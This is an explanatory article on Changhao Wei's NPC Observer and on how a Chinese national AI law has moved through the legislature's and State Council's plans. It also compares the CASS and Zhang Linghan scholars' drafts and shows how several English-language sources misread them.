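# Changhao Wei on China's draft AI law and legislative agenda

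## Who is Changhao Wei, and what does NPC Observer do?

Changhao Wei is a legal scholar who founded and edits NPC Observer, an English-language website about China's national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC). China has no single, comprehensive national law on AI, although legislators, officials and academics have been discussing one since at least 2023. Wei has written about the prospect mostly in passing, while covering legislative plans, delegates' proposals and amendments to other statutes. His comments draw on a close knowledge of how the legislature works, and readers need some of that knowledge to follow them.

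Wei was born and raised in China. His Jamestown Foundation contributor biography, *Changhao Wei*, lists a law degree from Harvard and a postdoctoral fellowship at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, where he studied the legislative process and how China enforces its constitution. He founded NPC Observer in October 2016, went to Yale in 2021, and added a newsletter, NPC Observer Monthly, in June 2023. In *About NPC Observer Monthly*, Wei describes the aim as helping English-language readers understand China's legislature, and promises never to add a paywall.

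Wei (2026) told subscribers in May that the Yale fellowship would end in July and that he was still working out his next steps. He said the newsletter would become sporadic, and the site would pause its in-depth analyses and explainers but keep covering legislative sessions, public consultations and major news. The site would turn ten in October, and he had "every intention of keeping it going." In August it published an unsigned preview of that month's legislative session. By early December 2026, no public notice had surfaced of a new job for Wei or of anything marking the anniversary.

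### The legislature, the cabinet and the Party

The NPC has nearly 3,000 delegates and meets in full once a year, in March, for about a week. On paper it is the highest organ of state power, with authority to amend the constitution, fill the top state offices and approve the budget. Most lawmaking happens in the NPC Standing Committee (NPCSC), which usually meets every two months and has 175 members, elected by the NPC from among its delegates. In *Changhao Wei* (2023), Tiezzi's interview with him for The Diplomat, Wei said that the NPCSC had passed almost 25 pieces of legislation a year over the previous decade, while the full NPC had averaged two. Almost 90 percent of the laws then in force came from the NPCSC.

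NPC Observer's *FAQs* describe a few smaller bodies that do much of the legislature's work. The Council of Chairpersons, the NPCSC's 16-member leadership, effectively sets the agenda of each session and approves the annual plans. The Legislative Affairs Commission, a professional staff of more than 200, writes those plans and revises bills as they advance. Ten special committees, made up of delegates, each cover a field such as the economy or the environment.

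The State Council, China's cabinet, is outside the legislature, but its ministries draft many of the bills that the NPCSC later passes, and it issues regulations of its own. The Communist Party is above all of these institutions. China Daily's *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation* (2026), an official account of the procedure, describes the whole process as under the "centralized and unified leadership" of the Party's Central Committee. Wei said in the Diplomat interview that the NPC must seek the Party's instructions on major issues in lawmaking and that it shapes its agenda around the Party's priorities. Party bodies led by Xi Jinping have also sometimes reviewed draft laws.

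### How a bill becomes law

A law normally starts as an entry on a legislative plan, a published list of intended legislation. The NPCSC issues one plan for each five-year term and another every year. The Legislative Affairs Commission collects proposals for the five-year plan and ranks them by urgency and readiness. Each project has a lead drafter, often a ministry, which can spend years consulting other agencies and private parties and repeatedly revising the text.

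A ministry cannot submit its draft to the legislature itself. The National People's Congress (2021) rules of procedure allow the State Council, the top court and several other central bodies to submit bills, but not individual ministries. The same is true of bills submitted to the NPCSC. The State Council, China's cabinet, therefore has to approve a ministry's draft and submit it in its own name.

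That can take more than a decade. State Council agencies asked for public comment on changes to the 2003 Road Traffic Safety Law in 2015 and again in 2021, but the State Council did not submit a full revision until August 2026. The 2021 draft included a new provision on road-testing and eventually selling automated vehicles. According to NPC Observer's August preview, *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026), it was unclear how much of that draft had survived. A ministry's draft for public comment is therefore weak evidence that a law is near or of what it will contain.

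Once the NPCSC has a bill, the Council of Chairpersons decides when to put it on the agenda. By default, NPCSC members review it at three separate sessions before they vote. At the first review, a senior official from the drafting body usually explains the text, and members then discuss it in small groups. Between sessions, the Legislative Affairs Commission and the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee gather opinions, now normally including the public's, and produce a new draft. The bill passes if a majority of all NPCSC members vote for it. The president, who has no veto, then signs an order of promulgation.

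NPC Observer worked out the timing from 51 bills that went through this process in the previous legislative term. They took about ten months on average from first review to passage, and typically 6 to 14 months. The longest wait is usually between the first and second reviews, because the NPCSC's internal rules call for settling the major issues by the second. Two reviews are enough when there is broad agreement, and a narrow amendment or an emergency measure can pass after one. In rare cases, contentious bills need four or more. A handful of important bills go from the NPCSC to the full NPC for a final vote in March.

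The site uses these regularities to make forecasts that outsiders can check. In August 2026, it expected a new law against cross-border corruption to pass "after two or three reviews." The bill went before the session that opened on August 25, according to People's Daily's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The NPCSC adopted it at its next session, on November 6, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The forecast was correct, since the bill passed after two reviews, but it was an easy one because most new laws take two or three. The project took about three years to go from the five-year plan to adoption, even though it had been a top priority in the plan since the fall of 2023 and appeared in a major Party decision in 2024.

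### What happens to delegates' proposals

NPC delegates seem to have a more direct route. During the March session, a delegation or a group of at least 30 delegates can introduce a delegate bill (议案) that calls on the legislature to act, usually by passing a law. A delegate acting alone can submit only a "suggestion," which may go to a ministry or another body.

NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024), an explainer that Wei has since said he wrote, describes what usually happens to these bills. The Presidium, which runs the session, can put a delegate bill to the full NPC, but in the 45 years before the explainer appeared it had done so during an ongoing session only once, in 1993, on a matter concerning Hong Kong. One reason is that organizers fix the agenda in advance. Another is that many of the bills are not ready for a vote. In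 2021, the last year with data, only 51.8 percent came with a legislative text.

The Presidium instead refers the bills to the special committees. Over the next four to six months, each committee consults the bills' sponsors and the relevant ministries and Party bodies. In October or December, it reports to the NPCSC on what should happen to each bill. Delegate bills are not public, so these reports are the main source on what the bills propose. The reports also often give the status of drafting projects.

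The wording of a committee's reply depends on how close the proposal is to becoming law. If the subject is already on a legislative plan, the committee generally tells the drafters to study the bill and move faster. If the subject isn't on a plan but the committee thinks it should be, it may recommend adding it "in due course." If the committee considers the idea premature, it may point to existing rules or suggest starting with lower-level ones.

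The explainer's worked example is a 2023 bill for an AI law. The committee responsible for science and education noted that State Council agencies had done preliminary research on issues such as privacy and liability for harm. It promised to urge them to speed up drafting, so that an AI law could enter an annual plan "when the conditions are ripe." The committee set no date and left others to decide whether to submit anything.

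Delegate bills do have some influence. The explainer relies on Xing Binwen, a law professor at Jilin University, who reviewed committee reports on 10,072 of them from 1983 to 2015. Xing found that they affect lawmaking indirectly, for instance by getting a project onto a plan or by making drafters report on their progress every year. Some bills have a faster effect. In 2021, one on protecting black soil led an NPC committee to draft and submit a law that same year.

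The number of these bills has dropped sharply, from an average of 465 a year between 2013 and 2022 to 269 in 2025 and 226 in 2026, the lowest in at least two decades. Wei (2025), in *May 2025*, tentatively attributes the drop to stricter vetting before submission. The NPCSC now arranges for ministries to brief delegates on their priorities, and the delegations appear to screen out proposals that are weak or politically unsuitable. Suggestions have not fallen in the same way, and Wei suspects that proposals with a single signature are harder to control. If he is right, the bills that still get through tend to match what the agencies already want, and a new delegate bill on AI is weaker evidence of independent pressure than it would have been ten years ago.

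### How NPC Observer works

Much of the site is reference material, including "bill pages" for individual laws. NPC Observer's page for the *Rules of Procedure of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress*, for example, gives the current text in Chinese and English, the dates of adoption and amendment, the bill's status and the principal drafter. The site previews each NPCSC session, announces public consultations, analyzes the annual plans and summarizes what the special committees say about delegate bills.

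NPC Observer also hosts official documents, including drafts that the legislature later changed. Its *NPC 2026* (2026) coverage collected the submitted drafts of key documents from the March session, along with the vote on each bill and resolution. One of these drafts is the English text of *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2026), by Zhao Leji, the NPCSC's chairman. Readers can compare it with the final version to see what the delegates' week of discussion changed.

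The method depends on the legislature announcing its business, which it does not always do. In an article in The Diplomat's *China legislature* archive, Wei argues that since 2020 the NPC has been adopting more and more bills without prior notice.

NPC Observer is a small operation. In *Year in Review*, Wei and Taige Hu (2025), his co-author on several pieces, counted 35 posts on the main site that year and almost 128,000 pageviews. They also said large language models had made it much easier to translate long, jargon-heavy policy reports, and that they planned to publish more of them. Posts on the main site are often unsigned and use "we." Wei writes the newsletter as himself, which he has said lets him be "more casual or tentative," so his remarks about AI there may be more tentative than those on the main site.

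Very little of this output is about AI. None of the eight developments that Wei and Hu chose as the most notable of 2025 concerned it. NPC Observer Monthly published a dozen issues between late May and the end of that year, on subjects including national parks, price wars and infectious diseases, and none has AI in its title. The closest is an October issue whose subtitle lists amendments to the Cybersecurity Law. The titles for the second half of 2024 in NPC Observer Monthly's *Sitemap* show the same pattern. This is because the site follows the legislature's work, and the legislature has had no AI bill before it.

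In Table.Briefings' *Changhao Wei* (2025), an interview from just before that year's NPC session, Wei said that he and his colleagues at Yale work on issues including regulatory reform, data governance and AI regulation. They run exchanges with Chinese scholars and, where possible, officials. He added that China was actively developing all the areas he listed and looking at foreign practice. He did not say whether or when China would adopt a comprehensive AI law.

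### Is the legislature a rubber stamp?

Foreign news reports often call the NPC a rubber stamp, and NPC Observer accepts that description for the full congress, which has never voted down a bill, a report, a budget or a nomination. In the March 2026 tallies that Wei (2026) reposted in his newsletter, the government's annual work report passed by 2,759 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions. Dissent used to be more visible. Wei told Table.Briefings that approval of the top judicial bodies' reports once fell to around 80 percent under Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor. He thinks it has recovered partly because political loyalty now matters more in choosing delegates.

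Wei says in both interviews that the annual March meeting is the wrong place to judge the legislature he has spent ten years watching. Delegates can speak for their constituents on matters such as health care and housing, though not on political rights, and they mostly do so outside that meeting. The NPCSC also changes the bills it receives, sometimes drastically, after hearing from ministries, local governments, experts and the public. Only one bill, an amendment to the Highway Law, has ever failed to win a majority there. By NPC Observer's count, the NPCSC has shelved four more indefinitely, the latest in 2017. The site also points to the 2016 law on foreign non-governmental organizations, whose final text was much milder than the earlier drafts.

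These examples show that drafts change between submission and passage, but they seldom show who changed them. A ministry or a Party body may have had more to do with the changes than any legislator. The site says "heated behind-the-scenes debates" likely led to the softening of the 2016 law. The Economist reported in 2012 that the NPCSC pushed back against the Party leadership, but the site expresses doubt that it still does.

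Wei does not really dispute any of this. He told Tiezzi that the NPC had grown stronger under Xi relative to other state institutions, since it drafts more of the important laws itself and gets involved earlier when other bodies do the drafting. He also said that the purpose was to make it "a more effective agent of and proxy for the party." In his account, the legislature matters because it settles the details of the law and because its documents contain information found nowhere else. But his view on whether it can refuse the Party is close to the critics'.

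Practically every bill that reaches the NPCSC, on AI or any other subject, eventually passes in some form. Before a bill gets there, it is harder to predict whether the drafters will finish a text and whether the leadership will want it on the agenda.

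## How close has the AI law come to the legislature's agenda?

The NPCSC has mentioned AI in every annual plan since 2024 but has not scheduled an AI bill for review in any of them. The State Council included a draft AI law in its 2023 and 2024 plans, but has since promised AI legislation without naming a law. Whether this is progress depends on what the different entries mean.

### How to read a legislative plan

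The NPCSC's five-year plan is the broadest agenda. The current plan, which runs until 2028, sorts projects into three categories in descending order of priority or readiness (NPC Observer, 2023). Category I has 79 projects and Category II has 51. Category III contains research projects, which the NPCSC marks for further study without committing to a bill. The Party's central leadership has to approve the plan, so even a research project has some political backing.

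The annual plan is more concrete. The Council of Chairpersons approves it in principle in December and revises it in April, and the NPCSC publishes it in May. It starts with two lists of bills for review that year. In 2024, one list had 16 bills already before the NPCSC, and the other had 23 that it would consider for the first time. The plan then leaves room for unlisted bills that Party policy may require. The backup projects (预备审议项目) come last. NPC Observer (2024) describes these as bills that will most likely pass eventually but are "unlikely to come before the NPCSC" that year.

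The NPCSC chairman's annual work report gives an earlier indication each March. In *March 2024*, Wei (2024) called the bills listed there "only a preview." He expected the final plan to contain more projects than the report and to list a few of the report's bills as backup projects.

The NPC Standing Committee's annual plans can be used to check what NPC Observer says about backup projects. The 2024 plan, *全国人大常委会２０２４年度立法工作计划* (2024), lists 22 of them. (NPC Observer counted 23, probably because one entry covers two related laws on state assets.) In the 2025 plan, *全国人大常委会２０２５年度立法工作计划* (2025), three of the 22 were already under review, nine were due for a first review, and ten were still backup projects. So 19 of the 22 did stay off the 2024 agenda, and more than half of the 22 had moved up a year later.

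Projects can also move down the agenda. The NPCSC scheduled a revision of the State Compensation Law for a first review in 2025, but its *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists the revision as a backup project again. A new Telecommunications Law has been a backup project in all three years.

The State Council's plan instead covers what the cabinet itself intends to produce. It opens with a numbered list of bills to submit to the NPCSC, along with the ministry or agency drafting each one. The next sentence lists further bills that the State Council is only "preparing to submit" (预备提请), without their drafters. The rest is mostly about the State Council's own regulations.

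A bill normally leaves the State Council's plan once the State Council has submitted it, which can confuse people who don't also read the NPCSC's plan. In May 2026 the legal blog China IP Law Update noted that the Trademark Law was missing from the State Council's plan. According to a correction in the blog's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), Wei pointed out that the law was in the NPCSC's plan instead. The NPCSC had already begun reviewing the bill, so the State Council no longer needed to submit it.

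### 2023 and 2024: a draft law in one plan and a research topic in the other

The AI law first appeared in the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), the project list for that year's plan. The "draft Artificial Intelligence Law" (人工智能法草案) was among the bills the State Council was preparing to submit, separate from the 17 it intended to submit. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) reported the entry in June as a plan to prepare a draft for review.

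Three months later, the NPCSC's five-year plan included legislation on the "healthy development" of AI, but only as a research project. The two entries are compatible because the State Council had ministries working on a text, while the NPCSC was not promising to take it up before 2028.

The State Council and the NPCSC both published new plans in May 2024. The State Council's plan listed 21 bills for submission, according to *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan* (Wininger, 2024). The newsletter Geopolitechs (2024) reported that the draft AI law was again a preparatory project. The bills Wei excerpted from the official English translation of the NPCSC's March work report did not include an AI law, and the NPCSC's annual plan did not schedule one.

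How the NPCSC's 2024 plan treated AI is less clear, because NPC Observer and Wei have described it differently. The site's post on the plan covers the 23 backup projects, then adds that, besides "these titled projects," the plan directs research on several subjects, including the healthy development of AI. This suggests that AI ranked below the backup projects. But Wei (2025) reported in *February 2025* that an NPC committee had described AI legislation as a backup project in the same plan.

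The Chinese text supports both descriptions. The AI entry is under the heading for backup projects, in the same long sentence as the 22 named laws, so the committee was right about where it belongs. But the entry has no title. The sentence lists laws to enact, then laws to amend, and then items to "research" (研究), which are a comprehensive law on finance and "legislative projects" (立法项目) on taxation, internet governance and the healthy development of AI. NPC Observer was therefore right to separate these from the named laws.

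At the end of the sentence, the NPCSC told the responsible bodies to step up both research and drafting, and said it would arrange a review depending on the circumstances. It was now asking for a draft, which went further than the five-year plan. It still had not decided what to call the draft, or at least did not say.

### The Fang Yan bill and the "framework draft"

The NPC's committee for education, science, culture and public health made this remark at the end of 2024 in its answer to a delegate bill. At that year's March session, Fang Yan and other delegates had proposed an AI law to regulate how China develops and applies the technology. They particularly wanted stronger protection for state secrets and measures against AI-driven espionage.

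According to Wei, the committee disclosed that the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the drafting of an AI law and had drawn up a "framework draft." The committee was also doing its own research and promised to urge the relevant bodies to speed up. The framework draft was a step forward from the year before, when a committee had mentioned only preliminary research by State Council agencies. The disclosure is also the most specific information about the drafting that Wei has reported.

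Wei does not explain what a framework draft is. The term suggests an outline of the law's structure and main provisions, short of a full text, but that is an inference. Other projects in the same newsletter give some idea of how far along the AI law was:

| Project | Place in the five-year plan | Status at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change law | Research project | The environment ministry had completed a draft |
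| AI law | Research project | The science ministry had a "framework draft" |
| Digital economy law | Category II | An NPC committee and 18 agencies had been drafting since May |
| Chips law | Wei mentions none | The planning agency questioned whether China needed one yet |

The AI law was clearly ahead of the chips law, which had no official support. But the climate law had the same low rank in the five-year plan as the AI law, as well as a finished draft, and the NPCSC has not named it in either of its annual plans since. A ministry can finish a draft without getting it onto the agenda, and for the AI law the ministry had only a framework.

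### 2025: the State Council stops naming the law

Wei (2025), in *March 2025*, counted 34 bills for the year in the NPCSC's March 2025 work report. AI was not among them. In a separate sentence, the NPCSC promised to "intensify research on legislation in emerging sectors such as artificial intelligence," along with the digital economy, big data, autonomous driving, the low-altitude economy (drones and other low-flying aircraft) and aerospace.

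The State Council's plan changed more. The 2025 plan, *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, lists 16 bills for submission and another 25 in preparation, and the AI law is in neither group. The draft law had been in preparation for two years, and the committee had reported a framework draft only months earlier. The list does not include a reason for the omission. According to a line from the plan that Zhang quotes in *What do China’s plans for ‘comprehensive’ new AI law mean*, the authorities would still "promote the legislative work for AI development."

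A bill can also disappear because the State Council has submitted it, as happened with the trademark bill. The NPCSC's 2025 plan has no AI bill under review, so that did not happen here. The drafting may have stalled, or the State Council may have decided to keep working without committing itself to a particular law.

The NPCSC's own wording became slightly firmer. The NPCSC again listed AI as an untitled item among the backup projects, but it dropped the verb "research" from in front of the item. It kept the instruction to step up research and drafting. It may have dropped the verb only to tidy the sentence after removing the item on finance.

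The Finance Law shows how an untitled item can advance. In 2024 the "comprehensive law on finance" was in the same position as AI. A year later it had its current title, and the NPCSC had scheduled it for a first review. The State Council also listed it for submission and named the central bank and three other agencies as its drafters. It still took longer than planned. The drafters published a text for comment on March 20, 2026, according to ADVANT Nctm's *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026), and the NPCSC had to schedule the first review again for that year. The AI legislation does not yet have a title, which was the first of these steps.

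In February 2026, Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* covered the next set of committee reports but left out recurring proposals with "no meaningful updates," including the "closely watched" AI law. The ministry may still have been working on the law, but Wei, who reads these reports for such details, found nothing worth adding since the framework draft of a year earlier.

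### 2026: stronger language, but still no bill

Officials talked about AI legislation more in 2026, though they were still promising research. In the March work report, Zhao promised to "strengthen legislative research in artificial intelligence and other sectors." AI was the only sector named, whereas the year before it had been one of six. Three days later the justice minister, He Rong, said that China would accelerate research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026).

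On April 24 a spokesperson for the legislature previewed the NPCSC's annual plan. In Wei's (2026) translation, the plan had 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review, "along with a number of backup projects." The spokesperson named the bills on the two lists, and none was about AI. AI could still have been among the backup projects, which the spokesperson did not list.

The NPCSC and the State Council both published their plans on May 11. The NPCSC's plan again lists AI as an untitled item at the end of the backup projects, with the same instruction as in 2025. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), a short summary of the two plans, does not mention AI.

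Only the State Council's plan had new language. In the preface, the State Council wrote that "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence will be accelerated," in China IP Law Update's translation. It also promised better legislation on things AI systems share, such as data, computing power and algorithms, and better rules for important applications. But the plan lists 14 bills for submission and 28 in preparation, and none of them is an AI law. On paper, the law was therefore less advanced in 2026 than in 2023, when the State Council had a named draft in preparation.

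Two weeks later, Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, repeated the promise at a press conference. MLex's *China's justice ministry, top court step up AI legislative push* (2026) reported that the ministry would "speed up legislation" on AI. The Chinese wording in Ji's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026) is more cautious. There, the ministry is to speed up "researching and advancing" (研究推进) comprehensive legislation, which leaves open how much of the work is still research.

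Wei wrote in early May that NPC Observer expected to cover the NPCSC's plan that month, but no such post has surfaced. He also does not appear to have published an interpretation of the State Council's new language. His general explanation of backup projects suggests that an AI bill was unlikely to reach the NPCSC in 2026, though this is an inference and he did not make that forecast himself.

An AI bill could still have arrived early. Backup projects sometimes move up during the year, and the State Council's list can help show which ones. The Lawyers Law was a backup project in the NPCSC's 2026 plan, but the State Council listed it among the 14 bills to submit. By August, the legal profession was one of the headline subjects in NPC Observer's preview of that month's NPCSC session. AI was not a headline subject, and the State Council had not listed an AI bill for submission.

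The other possible route for an AI bill was the clause that leaves room for unlisted bills, which would allow the NPCSC to take one up without changing its plan. In 2026 the NPCSC added "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力) to the purposes that could justify an unlisted bill. This is the Party's term for growth driven by advanced technology, and Zhao's report had used it in the same sentence as AI. But the clause is broad enough to cover many other bills, so it is only a weak sign that an AI bill was coming.

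### Does "comprehensive legislation" mean a single law?

Zhang, writing in the South China Morning Post, took the State Council's phrase as the first confirmation that China was drawing up a "comprehensive law" on AI. There is a good case for that reading. The State Council dealt separately with common elements, such as data and algorithms, and with particular applications, so an overarching law is the most natural meaning of "comprehensive legislation." The science ministry had also been drafting something that the committee called an AI law. And when the NPCSC wrote about a comprehensive law on finance in 2024, the result was a single bill.

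But the finance example also supports the opposite reading. The NPCSC's term for finance was 综合性法律, where 法律 means a law or laws passed by the legislature. Ji's report gives the 2026 phrase for AI as 综合性立法. The noun 立法 can mean legislation in general or the activity of legislating, and it does not show whether there will be one text or several. In its 2024 plan, the NPCSC used both nouns in the same sentence and chose 法律 for finance but 立法 for AI.

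The phrase might not refer to a law passed by the NPCSC. At the May press conference, Wu counted both the 60 bills submitted to the NPCSC and the 165 regulations issued or revised by the State Council as the government's legislative work over the previous five years. So a broad State Council regulation on AI would also be legislation. It would rank below a law, and the State Council could adopt it without the NPCSC.

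The NPCSC's phrase, "the healthy development of AI," is just as open. The NPCSC's 2026 plan has a new untitled item next to AI, on agricultural protection and promotion. That item seems to come from a promise Wei reported in the February newsletter. The NPC's agriculture committee had promised to push for projects on that subject after considering proposals for two laws, a new one on agricultural insurance and a revision of the existing one on farm mechanization. If the new item is the result, a single phrase in this part of the plan covers two laws, and the AI phrase could too.

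The wording still most likely means a single AI law, mainly because a ministry was already drafting one. But neither body has committed to one in these plans. It would be a clearer sign if the State Council listed an AI law by name among the bills it intends to submit, with a ministry responsible for the draft, as it did for the Finance Law in 2025.

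## What standing do the scholars' drafts have, and how have they been misread?

The science ministry has not published its framework draft, so the only full texts of a Chinese AI law are model statutes written by academics. These scholars' drafts have no official standing. Two are available in English, and foreign readers have sometimes mistaken one for the government's own text.

### Two model statutes

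A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, released version 1.0 of its Model Law in August 2023. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, provides the English text in *Translation* (2023). The Model Law centers on a "negative list" of AI products and services that would need a government permit. A new National AI Office would write the list based on each kind of AI's importance to the economy and society and the harm it could do if attacked or misused.

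The permit would cover research and development as well as release, so a company might need permission before it started training a model. Applicants would have to be legal entities established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. The office would normally have 45 days to decide. Providers of anything off the list would only have to file some information with regulators within ten working days of launch. How strict this would be depends on what goes on the list, which the drafters left to the office.

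The other draft came out in March 2024. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, wrote it with five other academics and an engineer from a research institute under the industry ministry. The English version, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), proposes that existing departments each supervise AI in their own field, with a national mechanism to coordinate them. It doesn't propose a new regulator or a general permit system.

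Zhang Linghan's group reserves its strictest rules for "critical AI." This includes AI in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models (large models on which other products are built) above a certain size, which the draft does not specify. A provider would have seven working days to register after regulators told it that its system was critical. Developers and providers would also have to assess the system's risks at least once a year and appoint someone responsible for its safety.

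| | Model Law 1.0 | Zhang Linghan's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who regulates | A new National AI Office, with help from other departments | Existing departments, under a coordination mechanism |
| What needs permission | Developing or providing anything on the negative list | Certain uses, such as self-driving vehicles, and anything for which other laws require a license |
| Who is liable for harm | Developers and providers that breach their duties, unless they prove they were not at fault | Providers that breach their duties; for critical AI, providers that cannot prove they were not at fault |
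| Copyrighted training data | No specific exception | Free use without permission, on conditions |
| Maximum fine for a company | RMB 50 million (about $7 million) or 4% of annual revenue | RMB 50 million or 5% of annual revenue |

The liability rules differ mainly in who has to prove what. Under the Model Law, developers and providers of any AI would have to disprove fault, but only if they had breached a legal duty. Under Zhang Linghan's draft, someone harmed by AI would have to show that the provider had broken a rule, unless it was critical AI. Users who were at fault would also be liable. A company that supplied a foundation model would share liability if it failed to act when it knew, or should have known, that a customer was using the model illegally. Suppliers of open-source models would be exempt.

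The draft from Zhang Linghan's group would let developers train on copyrighted works without asking or paying the owners, as long as they clearly marked the source. The use would also have to differ from the work's original purpose, and could not interfere with normal use of the work or unreasonably harm the owner. Courts could read those conditions broadly or narrowly. The Model Law has only general language about respecting intellectual property and exploring new rules for it.

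### Why neither draft is a bill

Both titles describe the texts as suggestions from experts or scholars, and both texts leave the effective date blank. More importantly, the drafters cannot submit a bill. The National People's Congress rules reserve that power for certain central state bodies and groups of delegates, which excludes universities and CASS.

A scholars' draft can still influence a bill if the official drafters borrow from it. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a collection of expert comments on the Model Law, Graham Webster wrote that such texts sometimes feed directly into legislative work. But his main example is a personal information law that a government office asked a CASS team to work on. The team produced a draft in 2005, and the project then stalled for years. By the time officials resumed it, technology and the law had changed, and little of the 2005 draft is visible in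 the law that took effect in 2021.

A group of delegates could also use an academic draft as the text of a bill, since many delegate bills lack a legislative text. NPC Observer describes one case, which it calls a one-off, in which a well-drafted delegate bill had a direct effect. In 2007, the NPCSC based an amendment to the Civil Procedure Law mainly on a bill from that year's session. The bill's lead sponsor was the president of a provincial high court.

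Legal scholars and government officials also meet regularly. Geopolitechs reported that an official gave a keynote speech on the AI law in 2024 at an annual technology law conference attended by both groups. But such contact doesn't show that the science ministry has used either draft, and there is no way to check until the ministry publishes its own.

Wei does not appear to have commented publicly on either draft. His newsletters on the delegate bills of 2023, 2024 and 2025 all came out after the Model Law and mention the proposed AI law, but none mentions a scholars' draft. There are no known social media posts by him on the subject either, although old posts are hard to search.

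### What the drafts are good for

The drafts are still useful despite having no official standing. Webster called the Model Law an early indication of how some influential policy thinkers were approaching the government's project. Its lead author, Zhou Hui, was deputy director of the CASS office for cyber and information law and chaired a research project on AI ethics and regulation. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, which produced the translation, thought the draft's structure and the risks it covered were the most useful things to look at at such an early stage.

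Zhou found the draft vague about which AI would count as high-risk. But he noted that it would require developers of foundation models to have an independent supervisory body, made up mostly of outsiders, and to publish a social responsibility report every year. Some other provisions were meant to keep humans in control of AI systems. He took this as evidence that Chinese and foreign experts' concerns about the most advanced models were converging to some extent.

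Both groups of scholars wanted special duties for foundation models, a trial scheme in which companies could test products with reduced liability, and jurisdiction over AI activity abroad that affects China. Because two separate groups proposed them, these ideas seem more likely to appear in an official bill than the permit system, which only one group proposed. The groups disagreed on whether China needs a new regulator, so neither draft is a good guide to what the government will do about that.

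The evidence also gets weaker with age. The CASS team expected to replace version 1.0 with a version 2.0. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Model Law alongside case studies of self-driving vehicles and financial AI, where rules started as local experiments and grew into national standards. If a national law develops in the same way, it may draw more on those experiments than on any academic's draft.

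### An academic text presented as China's proposed law

Scholars wrote Zhang Linghan's draft, but its English version can give the impression that the government did. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), introduces it as "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law" that has circulated among legal scholars. A reader would naturally assume that the scholars were circulating a government draft.

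The translation carefully keeps the words "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars" in the title and lists all seven drafters with their employers. But someone who reads only the introduction could conclude that the Chinese government planned to let companies train on copyrighted works without paying. The introduction also says the draft allows this "in most cases," although that depends on how courts would apply the conditions.

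A related database entry, AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), has a milder version of the problem. Its title labels the text correctly, but the entry lists it as "proposed" on March 16, 2024, and notes that it has not been enacted, which is how one would describe a pending bill. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times was more accurate when it reported that scholars had unveiled a proposal that "could potentially shape" the coming law.

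According to Wei, a text becomes a bill when a body with the power to submit bills submits it. *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a Legal 500 guide for lawyers, correctly treats the academic drafts as clues to the possible direction of a law and says that no official draft has been published.

### Delegates' proposal reported as the NPC's

On June 17, 2025, the newspaper Legal Daily ran a front-page story about a proposed AI law. According to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law*, the headline credited the proposal to "Multiple NPC Representatives," meaning delegates to the legislature. Two English-language sources wrongly attributed it to the legislature itself. Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025), an entry in a database of technology regulation, states that the NPCSC announced a motion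 that day. Werner's *China's National People's Congress Proposes Comprehensive AI Law to Support National Development* (2025), a news item for the auditing company BABL AI, makes the same mistake in its headline.

Werner's first sentence is closer to the truth, because it attributes the proposal to representatives of the NPC. In the next paragraph, however, Werner writes that the NPC itself is calling for a unified law. Digital Policy Alert's editors were probably describing a delegate bill, since "motion" is a common translation of 议案. They listed it as "under deliberation," which is true only in the sense that a committee would have been considering its reply.

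Delegate bills commit the legislature to little and are not proposals by the NPC itself. By Wei's count, 134 of the bills that delegates submitted in March 2025 proposed new laws. In 2023, four delegate bills called for an animal cruelty law, but the responsible committee agreed with government agencies that such a law faced serious obstacles, and Wei concluded that it would not be "on the table any time soon."

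The timing of the Legal Daily story was also misleading. It appeared in June, but the NPCSC had published the list of that year's delegate bills, including this one, in early April. Delegates had also proposed an AI law in each of the previous two years.

According to Werner's summary, the proposal's sponsors wanted to sort AI into four groups: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency risks, and low-risk systems. This scheme is much closer to the European Union's AI Act than to either scholars' draft, so the sponsors do not seem to have simply adopted an academic text.

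### A backup project mistaken for momentum

Werner also reported that the AI law was a "preliminary review project" in the NPCSC's 2025 plan, and took this as a sign of "early-stage legislative momentum." The Chinese term is 预备审议项目, which Wei translates as "backup project." The word 预备 can mean "preparatory" but also "reserve," as in military reserves. "Preliminary review" sounds as if the NPCSC had begun to examine a bill, when it had no bill to examine.

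Wei's translation also fits the record better, since most of the named backup projects in the 2024 plan stayed off that year's agenda. Still, a place on the list matters somewhat, because more than half of those projects had moved up a year later. The AI law was an untitled item that had been in the same part of the plan the year before, and the State Council had just dropped the named draft law from its own plan. Werner would have had a reasonable case if the law had been newly added to the list under its own name.

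### Which errors Wei corrected

Wei does not appear to have publicly corrected any of these three errors, though he did point out the Trademark Law mistake, and the blog credited him. He published his translation of "backup project" about three months before Werner's article, as a general explanation for his readers. Applying it to Werner's article, or his account of delegate bills to the June headlines, is an inference from what he wrote.

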